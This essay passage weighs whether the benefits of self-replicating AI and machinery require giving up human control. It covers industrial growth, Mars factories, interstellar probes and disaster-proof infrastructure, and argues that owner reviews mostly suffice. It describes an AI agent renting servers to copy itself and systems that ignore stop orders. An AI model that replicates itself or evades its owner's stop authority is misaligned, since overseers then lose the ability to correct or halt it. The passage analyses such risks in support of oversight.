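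The point about difficulty applies poorly to software. A nanomachine that could survive in a forest would need parts that are useless in a factory. An AI agent that does office work can already open accounts, install programs and move money, and these are most of the skills it needs to rent a server and start a copy of itself. It would also find much the same surroundings everywhere on the internet, whereas a nanomachine in a forest would have to handle a complicated mixture of materials. Making a software agent independent therefore takes little extra effort, so preventing it would depend more on a ban.

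Nobody has built either kind of nanomachine, so the precedent is only a comparison of two designs. Drexler also had a reason to prefer the safer design, because fear of grey goo had damaged his field. But the reasoning doesn't depend on his motives. Anyone who thinks a particular benefit of AI requires free replication should be able to say why AI that replicates only on its owner's orders couldn't provide it.

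### Very fast industrial growth

Fast-growing industry may eventually have to do without human labour, because if people had to do even 1% of the work, that would limit how many robots it could build. But its owner could still review the industry before letting it expand.

Reviews would take some time. If an industry doubled every year and its owner stopped it for a month after each doubling to inspect it, ten years of growth would multiply output by about 600 instead of 1,024. That is a large difference, but the people who want the products would notice it less. Binder thinks roughly a tenfold increase would give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American. That increase takes a little over three doublings, so only three reviews would come before it, delaying it by three months. The delay would still be three months if the industry doubled every week.

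If the extra output included medicines that would save a million people a year, a three-month delay for reviews would lead to about 250,000 deaths, though the owner could reduce this number by making the medicines first. But the reviews would give people several chances to discover that they had lost control of the industry. An owner with a rival has more to lose by pausing, since a rival's industry that doubled every week would grow about twentyfold during a one-month review. The pressure to skip reviews therefore comes mostly from competition, and very little from the benefits.

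### Work far from Earth

Distance slows supervision but rarely prevents it within the solar system. A signal takes just over a second to reach the Moon and between 3 and 22 minutes to reach Mars. A Mars rover has to avoid rocks without waiting for instructions from Earth. But if a factory on Mars takes a year to build another factory, getting approval from Earth would add at most 44 minutes of signal delay, which is negligible.

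People can do some repairs from a distance. In November 2023 the probe Voyager 1, more than 24 billion kilometres away, began sending unreadable data. Engineers traced the fault to a memory chip and moved the affected code elsewhere. Each message took about 22 and a half hours to arrive, and it was five months before they had readable data again. Better self-repair would have saved most of that time without requiring NASA to give up ownership of the probe. A factory on Mars would need robots to replace worn parts, since nobody could send a mechanic quickly, but it could import its chips, which are light and hard to make.

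Other stars are a much harder case. Some scientists have suggested exploring the galaxy with probes that would build copies of themselves from the material around each star they reached. At 1% of the speed of light, a probe would need about 420 years to reach the nearest star, so waiting another eight and a half years for permission to copy itself would add little delay. At a distance of 1,000 light years, a probe would wait 2,000 years for a reply, four times as long as it would take to travel five light years to the next star. A recall order would be almost useless, since the copies would have moved on long before it arrived.

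The owner could instead set limits in advance. If each probe may make two copies, and copying stops after ten generations, there will never be more than 2,047 probes. This works only if no probe loses the limit through an error or a deliberate change, which nobody could check for centuries. Settling the galaxy is therefore the clearest case in which people would have to give up most of their control. Without replicating probes, they could send individual probes to the nearest stars but would learn nothing about most of the others. That would greatly disappoint some people, but it wouldn't deprive anyone of medicine, energy or cheap goods.

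### Infrastructure that must outlast a disaster

After a pandemic or nuclear war, survivors might need clean water, electricity and medicine but have few engineers. Machinery that kept itself running would be extremely valuable to them. It would have to repair itself, but with a stock of spare parts it could go a long time without making its own. If a city had 100 water pumps that each lasted ten years on average, about ten would fail each year. With 200 spares and a few robots to install them, the city could keep its water running for about 20 years without the robots having to make pumps or build another robot factory.

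Simpler precautions often work too. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which stores crop seeds inside an Arctic mountain, relies on permafrost to keep them frozen if its cooling system fails. The case for making parts locally is stronger for machinery that has to run for a century, because stockpiling spares becomes expensive and some parts decay in storage.

Such a system can't depend on regular approval from its owner, because it has to keep working when the owner is dead or can't be reached. It could instead run until somebody told it to stop, and pass the authority to stop it to a surviving official or to the people it served. This would preserve some human control but be less secure than requiring regular approval, since a thief might pretend to be the rightful successor, and a fault that made the system ignore the order to stop might go unnoticed for years.

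Owner-controlled machinery would stop being enough only if nobody survived. A few people might want machines to carry on even then, because they think AIs' lives would be valuable in themselves or hope that the machines could one day raise children from frozen embryos. Either aim would need a self-sufficient AI population, and the second would also need technology nobody has for growing and raising children. A society that refused to build such a population would give up some insurance against extinction, but it would also avoid the risk of the AIs causing extinction. For anyone who mainly wants people to survive, a shelter well stocked with food and spare parts seems a much better place to start.
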